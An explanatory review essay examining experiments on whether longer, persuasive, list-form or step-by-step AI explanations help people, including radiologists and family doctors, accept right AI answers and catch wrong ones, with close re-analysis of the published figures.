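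Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and still more confident when the explanations were long. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were over 100 times more likely if short explanations raised confidence compared with bare statements than if they made no difference, and 25 times more likely if long explanations raised it further than if they did not.

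The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.57 with bare statements and 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The Bayes factor was 0.23, meaning these results were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did.

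This matches the invented example of the expert who accepts 15 more of every 100 answers, right or wrong. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's, but Steyvers and colleagues do not report these choices by explanation length, so we don't know how length affected error-catching. But suppose a doctor acts on any answer she thinks is at least 80% likely to be right. If a long explanation raises each of her estimates by a few percentage points, she will act on more right answers and more wrong ones.

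The main reason for caution is that the participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time, less often than the model was on the same questions. They could not test a claim about momentum, as a physicist could, so a longer explanation gave them nothing they could check. Participants who expected to get more than half of the multiple-choice questions on a subject right were not clearly better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but that expectation implies much less expertise than professional training does.

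Accurate statements of certainty helped participants judge the models' answers more than long explanations did. With the models' default explanations, participants scored 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the ratings for which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, participants' score rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. This was a re-analysis rather than a new experiment, and they tuned the cut-offs on the same data, though most of the gain did not depend on the exact choice. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

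### Length as a sign of competence

Steyvers and colleagues think that their participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign that the model was reliable. But the long explanations also contained more reasons, and participants may have been responding to those. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen explanations with text that adds no information.

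In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) varied the length of reviews that experts read. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where researchers review others' submissions, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly gave 458 reviewers and senior reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review, along with the paper it discussed.

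The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality. Among the specific criteria, the gap was largest for coverage, which measured how fully the review dealt with the paper. The padded versions scored 0.83 points higher on that five-point scale, although they covered nothing more. Senior reviewers, who oversee the others, also preferred the padded versions, by 0.39 points. Judging the quality of a review differs from deciding whether a diagnosis is right, and the readers had little to lose by being generous. But length swayed them even though they worked in the field and could compare the review with the paper.

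The length of what people write is a poor guide to how much they know. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, asked 100 people to describe pictures on topics such as basketball and classic rock, then tested their knowledge of each topic. People who knew more did not clearly write more, but they included more specific facts. Those who scored above 90% on the test included about three times as many such facts as those who scored below 50%. Specific detail is therefore often a sign of knowledge in a human writer, but relying on it is riskier with a language model, which can produce drug names, doses and percentages in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

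The way companies train models may make this worse. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between alternative answers, and Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a sign of the same problem in Tulu, a small open model. The study used other language models as readers and looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the readers had accepted when they saw no working. Once they saw the working, the readers rejected 72% of these answers before Tulu was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all of Tulu's explanations more fluent, which removed clues to the wrong ones. Human readers may react differently.

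### Clinicians given more and more detail

Elaborate justifications can take forms other than prose. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested an AI system that classifies breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour. The system was right 81% of the time in its own tests. Twenty-eight clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, diagnosed ten images without the AI and then ten more at each of four levels of AI help.

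At the first level, the clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. The second added the probability of each of the three diagnoses, and the third marked where the AI located the tumour. The fourth also showed where the AI was more and less confident of finding tumour. The workload figures come from *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same clinicians. All figures in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical models. A dagger marks those that differ from the first level by more than chance would easily explain.

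| | Diagnosis only | With probabilities | With tumour location | With confidence in location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 73.6% | 74.1% | 66.3%† | 66.8%† |
| Decision time (study's units) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.40† |
| Trust in the AI | 3.03 | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.89 |
| Agreement with the AI | 3.22 | 3.17 | 3.26 | 3.08† |
| Ease of understanding | 3.18 | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.72† |
| Mental demand | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
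| Stress | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.46† | 1.29 |

The clinicians did better with the AI than without it at every level, but showing them the tumour's location lowered their accuracy by about seven points. Unlike the long explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the extra detail did not make people more trusting. It consisted of probabilities and outlines, which contain no fluent argument to persuade the reader.

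Attention explains part of the pattern. With the most detailed display, clinicians took longest and found the AI's suggestions hardest to understand. But accuracy had already fallen when they saw only the location, which hardly slowed them. A marked region should make it easier to check whether there is a tumour. It helps much less in judging whether the tumour is benign or malignant, and it may draw attention away from the rest of the image. Fok and Weld made this distinction between showing what an AI looked at and showing that it is right.

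The fall in accuracy may also be unrelated to the explanations. The clinicians all went through the levels in the same order, so they were more tired by the time they saw locations. The seven-point fall is also less than one image in a set of ten. A slightly higher AI error rate in the later sets would have made clinicians less accurate even if they followed the AI just as often as before. Rezaeian and colleagues report overall accuracy, not how often clinicians rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses. Agreement did not rise as detail increased, which counts against the idea that the displays made people more compliant.

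Clinicians reacted most clearly to a single number, the probability the AI gave its diagnosis. When it was below 90%, they trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probability, according to the companion paper. The paper also concludes that high probabilities led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but some of the figures behind this may have been swapped, because it reports a fall of 1.5 points with high probabilities as a clear effect and a fall of 8.7 points with low ones as chance.

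### Plain and persuasive explanations

If longer explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive explanations should make people follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this on 320 members of the public. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. For each case, they saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences or the person's occupation, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time.

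At each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation several paragraphs long. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write each explanation in a plain style, a persuasive style, or a propaganda style with logical fallacies. In a propaganda-style explanation, a 28-year-old manager wields her college degree "like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation had similar word counts, so the experiment compares several paragraphs with none and, separately, plain paragraphs with persuasive ones.

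The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and become less accurate, but neither happened. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups (*p* = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but the only clear increase (*p* = 0.03) over the AI's prediction alone came from the plain explanation, which was several paragraphs of ordinary prose. The propaganda had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it ridiculous.

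Relying more on an AI that is right 70% of the time should raise accuracy a little, but the researchers found that much of the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions, which can cancel the gain. With such an AI, accuracy stays the same if acceptance of wrong predictions rises about 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and an experiment of this size could miss a small change in accuracy.

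The explanations gave people nothing new to check. They repeated facts from the table with reasons why each one supported the prediction, so they could make a weak case look stronger but could not show that it was wrong. People who saw the propaganda also took much longer to respond. The researchers started timing only once the whole explanation had appeared, so display time alone does not explain the delay. People may have reread the explanation or tried to separate the facts from the rhetoric, but the extra time did not make them more accurate.

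### More claims to check

A long explanation can also help experts catch errors, because each extra claim is another place where a mistake might show. This seems to have happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions and an AI that was right on 60% of them. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found no clear benefit from short arguments on LSAT questions. The table compares four kinds of help.

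| What participants saw | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| AI's answer with probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI's answer with an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

Participants who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, more than any other group. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly in 47.5% of cases, also the highest rate but still less than half. The explanations therefore did more than make people more willing to agree. Such explanations suit logic questions because the question contains everything needed to check each step. A doctor who reads that a drug is safe in kidney disease cannot check the claim from the explanation alone.

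The amount of text alone cannot explain such differences, since two long formats have produced different results among radiologists. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that it matters more whether the text tells readers something they could not have worked out from the original explanation. Changing the style of a model's explanations did not help readers separate right answers from wrong ones, but adding outside information did. For mathematics problems, the researchers compared an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check.

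Most of the readers in these experiments were language models, which limits what the results reveal about people. Wording that matched the model's confidence did not help these AI readers either, though it seemed to help the human participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. The students correctly judged answers to competition problems 83.6% of the time without the model's working and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 that could easily be chance. Seeing the model's working raised accuracy from 55% to 85% for AI readers that had to respond without working through the problem themselves.

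The students could solve many of the problems themselves, so the working told them little new. A page of reasons for a familiar diagnosis may likewise tell a specialist little that she could not work out herself. If she has not yet seen the patient's latest scan, a short note that it contradicts the diagnosis could be more useful to her than the page of reasons.

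## Radiologists given a bare diagnosis, a list of diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested one short format (a bare diagnosis) and two long ones (a list of five possible diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning) on 101 American radiologists. Those who saw the reasoning made the most correct diagnoses. Those who saw the list, which was slightly longer than the reasoning, did little better than radiologists without AI. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also received slightly more accurate advice, and followed it slightly more often when it was right. This explanation is simpler and fits the figures better than the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong.

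### One model, three kinds of answer

The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a public *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, using a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists typed each diagnosis in their own words, as they would in practice. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images. They prompted GPT-4 to just diagnose the patient, to list and explain several diagnoses, or to explain its diagnosis step by step. The answers included GPT-4's own mistakes, which the researchers left uncorrected.

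Spitzer and colleagues print all three answers for one patient, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye. She had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and more masses in her liver. The short answer restated these findings and concluded that she had cancer that had spread, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma. "Near-bare" is therefore a fairer name for this format than "bare".

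The step-by-step answer named melanoma at once and supported it under six headings. Most sections repeated details from the case description and added a sentence of interpretation. One was headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description included no laboratory result. Surgeons had removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue for a diagnosis, so an attentive reader could have caught the overstatement.

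The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with a short reason for or against each. It did not include melanoma. So the three groups saw different advice about this patient, as well as different explanations. The advice also differed for other patients, which makes the results hard to interpret.

| | Near-bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
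|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the AI's answer | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases the AI diagnosed correctly | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 (first item), 16 of 20 (any item) | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

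Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the 24 radiologists without AI. It also beat the list group by 9.7 percentage points (interval 3.2 to 16.3) and the near-bare group by 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2). The lead over the near-bare group is about one and a half patients out of 20 per radiologist, and its interval barely excludes zero.

The formats ranked in the same order when specialists diagnosed cases from their own field, such as neuroradiologists looking at brains. Specialists scored 13.0 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than specialists without AI, 7.9 points higher with a near-bare diagnosis and 3.7 points higher with a list. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking its doctors would have given a hospital little basis for choosing between them.

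### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

The next table gives the share of cases in which radiologists made the same diagnosis as the AI. When the AI gave a list, the first item counts as its diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can come with a sound explanation if the AI describes the findings correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

| The AI's answer | Near-bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
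|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those who saw a near-bare answer. This suggests that the extra 126 words of reasoning didn't help them catch errors. Step-by-step reasoning looks much better when compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the list followed 63% to 80% of the wrong diagnoses.

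In *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press statement about the experiment, LMU University Hospital in Munich says that "short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence". This fairly describes the results for the lists, but the short answers fostered no more misplaced confidence than the step-by-step reasoning did.

The published percentages make it possible to work out where the 7.2-point lead over the near-bare group came from. There were 24 people in the near-bare group, and only one way of dividing its 15 right AI answers between sound and flawed explanations produces both 90.1% and 81.2%: 13 sound and two flawed. In the same way, the 16 right answers in the step-by-step group must have been half sound and half flawed. Combining the rows gives these totals:

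| | Near-bare diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI diagnoses accepted | 320 of 360 (88.9%) | 340 of 368 (92.4%) |
| Wrong AI diagnoses accepted | 34 of 120 (28.3%) | 28 of 92 (30.4%) |
| Error-catching rate | 71.7% | 69.6% |
| Discrimination | 60.6 points | 62.0 points |
| Correct diagnoses made by accepting the AI's, as a share of all cases | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The gap in the last row is 7.2 points, the same size as the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. About 4.4 of those points arose because the AI was right about one more patient in 20, and the other 2.8 because radiologists accepted its right diagnoses a little more often. Almost nothing remains for corrected errors to explain. (The step-by-step group had four wrong AI answers per person and the near-bare group five, so the step-by-step group may have found the correct diagnosis slightly more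 often per wrong answer. With so few patients, this could easily be luck.)

Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis also often failed to find the right one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. Since 73.9 points of its score came from accepting right answers, fewer than about 6 of a possible 20 points came from cases where the AI was wrong. The group rejected the AI's diagnosis in 70% of those 20 points' worth of cases but found the correct one in less than a third of them, so more than half of its rejections replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Some of these radiologists may have noticed a fault in the reasoning, while others may have preferred their own mistaken diagnosis.

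Flawed reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis either. When the AI's diagnosis was right, the step-by-step group followed it in 94.0% of cases with a flawed explanation and 90.8% of cases with a sound one. If radiologists had based their decisions on checking each step, a faulty step should have made them more suspicious. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis as correct from the scan and didn't mind how the AI had reached it, or perhaps they never checked the steps. Either way, they based their decisions on something other than the quality of the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues also note that the correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the AI.

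### Better advice or a better format

Spitzer and colleagues knew that the formats differed in accuracy and consider this realistic, because a doctor who asks for step-by-step reasoning may well get a better diagnosis too. The difference between 15 and 16 correct answers out of 20 is far too small to show that one prompt is better in general, but it still affected these radiologists' scores, because everyone in the step-by-step group saw the extra correct answer.

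The researchers separated the format from the quality of the advice with a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. Radiologists were still more likely to be right with step-by-step reasoning. Its coefficient was 0.504 (interval 0.094 to 0.914) against the near-bare diagnosis and 1.014 (0.646 to 1.383) against the list. These are differences in log-odds, so the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the near-bare diagnosis. A radiologist with a 75% chance of being right after a near-bare answer would have a chance of about 83% with step-by-step reasoning.

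This is the paper's best evidence that the format itself mattered, but it doesn't show that the format helped people catch errors. The regression estimates one average advantage across right and wrong advice, and the totals above suggest that much of it came from people accepting right advice more often. To test whether the format helped people catch errors, the researchers would have had to estimate the advantage separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

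The adjustment also treats all wrong answers with flawed explanations alike, although one might be an absurd diagnosis of an easy case and another a near miss on a hard one. When the AI gives a list, the paper normally counts it as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere among the five. If the regression used that rule, it counted the advice in three cases as good even though the first diagnosis was wrong, which would exaggerate the harm done by the list format.

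In another check, the researchers kept only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats or both wrong in all three. On these cases, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. The group without AI scored 77.6%, the near-bare group 89.6%, the step-by-step group 94.0% and the list group 95.8%. The list group had done worst of the three AI groups overall, but it scored slightly higher than the other two when the advice was equally accurate in all three formats.

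This check is also weaker than it appears. The percentages fit a set of eight cases (for example, 149 correct answers out of 192 from the 24 radiologists without AI). The AI was probably right in all eight. If it had been wrong in even one, the list group could hardly have reached 95.8%, since its members usually followed a wrong first item. The check therefore cannot show whether any format helps radiologists reject wrong answers, because it only compares how readily they accept right ones. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it drops the cases where AI help made the most difference.

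The researchers also adjusted for the length of the AI's answer, the time radiologists took and the length of what they typed. This reduced the lead of step-by-step reasoning over the near-bare diagnosis from 7.2 points to 2.5. Nearly every step-by-step answer was far longer than every near-bare one, so the regression had very little information to separate the effect of length from the effect of format, and the reduction doesn't establish that length was responsible.

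A better-controlled experiment would choose each diagnosis first, right or wrong, and then write it up in every format. Experiments that give every group the same wrong advice come closer to this.

### Why a list might mislead

Radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a list of diagnoses than when it came with step-by-step reasoning. Length cannot explain the difference, because both formats were about 200 words long. The result also fits poorly with Fok and Weld's account of verification, which suggests that lists should work better because they set the competing diseases side by side.

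Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete. A doctor who sees one may never think of a sixth disease, whereas a doctor who sees an argument for one disease remains free to consider others. They cite *Fault Trees* (1978, republished in 2012), in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. For some of the mechanics, they left out three of the seven main branches. Those mechanics needed to count the missing causes as "other problems", but they raised their estimate for that category by only about half as much as they should have, and non-mechanics did worse.

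Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half judged the probabilities of two named diseases and "none of the above". The other half judged the same list with three more diseases named. Doctors with the short list underestimated the diseases that weren't named. On average, they gave everything beyond the first two diseases a 50% chance, while doctors with the long list gave it 69%.

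This effect would make it harder to think of a diagnosis that the AI had omitted, but it can explain only part of the result. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases. The correct one was missing from the list in four of these, but it was listed second in the other three, and a list's apparent completeness is no reason to prefer its first item to its second.

The same experiment also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Doctors gave gastroenteritis a 31% chance on average when it was one of two named diseases, and 16% when it was one of five. Naming more diseases made each one look less likely, so a list of five should have weakened radiologists' belief in the first item. Spitzer and colleagues argue that five options create a stronger illusion of completeness than fewer would. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to their diagrams changed people's judgements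 only slightly.

The wording of the lists may matter more. The list for the woman with the eye tumour supported the first diagnosis and argued against the other four, calling them "less likely" or "least likely", although Spitzer and colleagues say in their discussion that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for each option. If the other lists followed this pattern, then in the three cases where the right diagnosis was listed second, radiologists read an argument for the wrong disease and against the right one. Such a list gives no reasons to doubt its first choice, even though it looks like a two-sided explanation. The reasons were also brief, since five diagnoses in 209 words leave about 40 words for each. A radiologist therefore had less to compare with the scan than one who read 189 words about a single disease.

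Naming alternative diagnoses without ranking them can make doctors more careful. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about a patient with fever and headache who took steroids. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also mentioned more serious possibilities, such as bleeding around the brain, 32% did.

### How much of the agreement was influence

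A radiologist who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have reached it independently. The AI's first item was wrong in seven cases for the list group, and its diagnosis was wrong in four cases for the step-by-step group, so the comparison involves partly different patients. If most doctors would make the same mistake on the extra cases without AI, the list would look more harmful than it was. Counting how often doctors without AI give the AI's wrong diagnosis would test this, but the figures above include no such baseline.

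In an earlier trial in Japan, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues gave 22 hospital doctors 16 written cases and two minutes for each (*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, 2021). The doctors could write down up to three diagnoses. Half of them also saw a list of ten from an AI, which included the right diagnosis in eight of the cases. Overall, the doctors' answers included the right diagnosis in 57.4% of cases with the list and 56.3% without it. When the list included the right diagnosis, the doctors who saw it did better (84.1% against 72.7%), and when it did not, they did worse (30.7% against 38.6%). Each of these differences could be due to chance, but together they are what we would expect if doctors relied on the list without being able to tell when it was wrong.

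In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada and colleagues then counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses matched an item on the AI's list. When the list lacked the right answer, 56.1% of diagnoses matched it among doctors who saw the list, compared with 39.9% among doctors who didn't. Only about 16 percentage points of the agreement therefore came from the AI, and the rest was coincidence. Radiologists choosing one diagnosis would match the AI's first item by coincidence less often than doctors with three guesses would match a list of ten. Even so, some of the 63% to 80% agreement in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues must be coincidental.

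In Japan, the list had less influence on more experienced doctors. Across all cases, it raised the share of matching diagnoses by 27 percentage points among interns and by 7 points among senior doctors, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the more experienced doctors said they thought of their own diagnoses first.

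Radiologists who commit to a diagnosis before seeing a list can benefit from it. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, two qualified radiologists and three trainees read 127 brain tumour cases alone and then again with lists from language models. According to ReachMD, an outlet for clinicians, the trainees' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 58.8% of cases with the lists, up from 48.0% without them. The qualified radiologists included the right tumour among their three diagnoses in 90.2% of cases, up from 80.7%. No group read the cases twice without AI, so part of the gain may come from a second look. The models had also received structured reports that the readers had not seen. Still, lists do not always hurt, and their effect may depend on whether a doctor reads them before or after forming an opinion.

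### A small experiment with an older model

With 23 to 30 people in each group, a few unusually good radiologists could change a group's average by several points. The figures on error-catching are even less reliable, because the 92 judgements of wrong step-by-step answers concern only four patients, and one easy-to-spot mistake among the four would change the rate a great deal. The researchers also excluded 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 of them because they did not finish. If more of the impatient or uncertain participants quit with one format than with another, the remaining groups were less comparable.

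The task was also simpler than a radiologist's normal work. A journal had picked one or two images that showed the problem, whereas a real scan contains hundreds, most of them normal. The radiologists had no deadline, and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues expect that lists could work better with a more accurate AI, because following the first diagnosis listed would less often be an error. The article dates the experiment to late 2025, which must be a mistake, because they had already published the same results as a preprint in March 2025.

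Even with GPT-4, a radiologist who copied every step-by-step diagnosis without looking at the scans would have scored 80%, more than any group did.

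## Family doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease with the same kinds of explanation

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, keeping the AI's diagnoses the same and varying only how they were presented. They conclude that written explanations make lay people follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, while experienced physicians resist its mistakes. The evidence is fairly good for lay people but much weaker for physicians, mainly because the physicians' task was so hard that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores.

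The article appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), gives the detailed results. Xu repeated the main figures for lay people in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news piece from his university department, Columbia DBMI, that accompanied the article.

### One diagnosis, four displays

Each lay person looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Beforehand, they read a short guide to the signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. An image-recognition model also classified each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw ten correct answers and two real errors from the model.

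The physicians also saw 12 photographs, but they had to name the disease. They entered up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, with help from software that completed the names of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a common rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. A separate group of 320 medical students did the same task.

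The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Another used a heat map to mark the parts of the photograph that most influenced the model. A third showed three similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The last gave a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

GPT-4V received the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, with instructions to justify that diagnosis in bullet points, as briefly as possible, and to list only signs it was certain of. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation therefore supported it without expressing doubt. The explanations could not be faithful to the other model's reasoning, because GPT-4V had no information about it. The experiment compares a prediction alone with a prediction plus a few confident lines, so it does not test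 long explanations.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether the participant or the AI gave a diagnosis first. In the human-first order, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. In the AI-first order, they saw the AI's diagnosis along with the photograph, gave their answer, and then reconsidered it with the AI's advice hidden. Only the human-first order has figures from both before and after participants saw the AI's diagnosis.

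### Lay people with right and wrong advice

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell once they saw the AI's advice.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
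| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, each point of accuracy lost when the AI was wrong was a point of added agreement with its wrong answers. Every display therefore raised acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. This is partly because someone who is right 70% of the time without help already agrees with most of the AI's right answers, so wrong advice has more opportunities to change their mind.

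Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Either difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 and 0.11). The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was about 11 points wider with written explanations, which is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.03). Written explanations still did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the bare prediction would be better if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

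Lay people did not seem to respond to the quality of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each heat map, set of photographs and written explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than the other two kinds. Zewe adds in MIT's account of the research, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

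In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is one of the signs in the guide participants had read. According to Xu and colleagues, the written explanations rarely invented signs but often relied on ambiguous ones that were only partly visible.

This complicates the idea that people catch errors when checking takes little effort. The reader could compare each bullet point with the photograph in seconds. But deciding whether a mole is asymmetrical enough to be worrying takes experience, while anyone can see that a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall. A lay person who reads about asymmetry and then looks for it will probably find some.

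Most of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. So the AI mainly helped people avoid mistaking moles for cancer, and did little to help them recognise cancer, which is more dangerous to miss.

### Physicians did best with the bare prediction

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right disease 16.1% of the time. Both figures rose steeply with the AI's help. The table gives the gains estimated by the researchers' statistical model, in percentage points.

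| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right | Right disease among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Written explanations helped physicians least, although they had helped lay people most. Physicians' first diagnoses improved by 8.1 points less with them than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the shortfall came from cases where the AI was right. Perhaps physicians doubted a correct diagnosis when they disagreed with a reason given for it, such as a sign they could not see in the photograph.

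When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any display. Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and catches bad explanations by checking the AI against it. But these physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong almost nine times out of ten, so checking the AI against them would often have led the physicians to reject it when it was right.

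The family doctors seem to have often kept their own diagnosis first. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about four cases out of five. This means they put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about 41% of the cases where it was correct. Many added it lower on their list instead, which let them use the advice without giving up their own idea. An expert who rarely puts the AI's diagnosis first will resist many of its mistakes, even if they are bad at recognising them.

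Written explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians. Among those who saw them, the more accurate physicians tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI there was almost no such relationship (0.08). This could help in practice, since a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a specialist. But a correlation can be high even if everyone is far too confident, and the reported *p*-value implies that this one comes from only about 26 people. Written explanations also raised physicians' confidence by 3.5 points on average, while the bare prediction had no clear effect.

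### Little accuracy to lose

Wrong advice can lower physicians' accuracy only on cases they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. If their accuracy started at 11.5%, the AI's mistakes could lower it by at most 11.5 percentage points, even if physicians accepted every one. Researchers call this a floor effect.

A rough calculation shows that the experiment could have detected little. If lay people were right about 70% of the time when the AI was wrong, written explanations made them lose about 30% of their right answers. The same proportional loss would lower the physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 points. With 26 physicians and two or three wrong AI answers each, the group would have lost about two of its roughly seven right answers.

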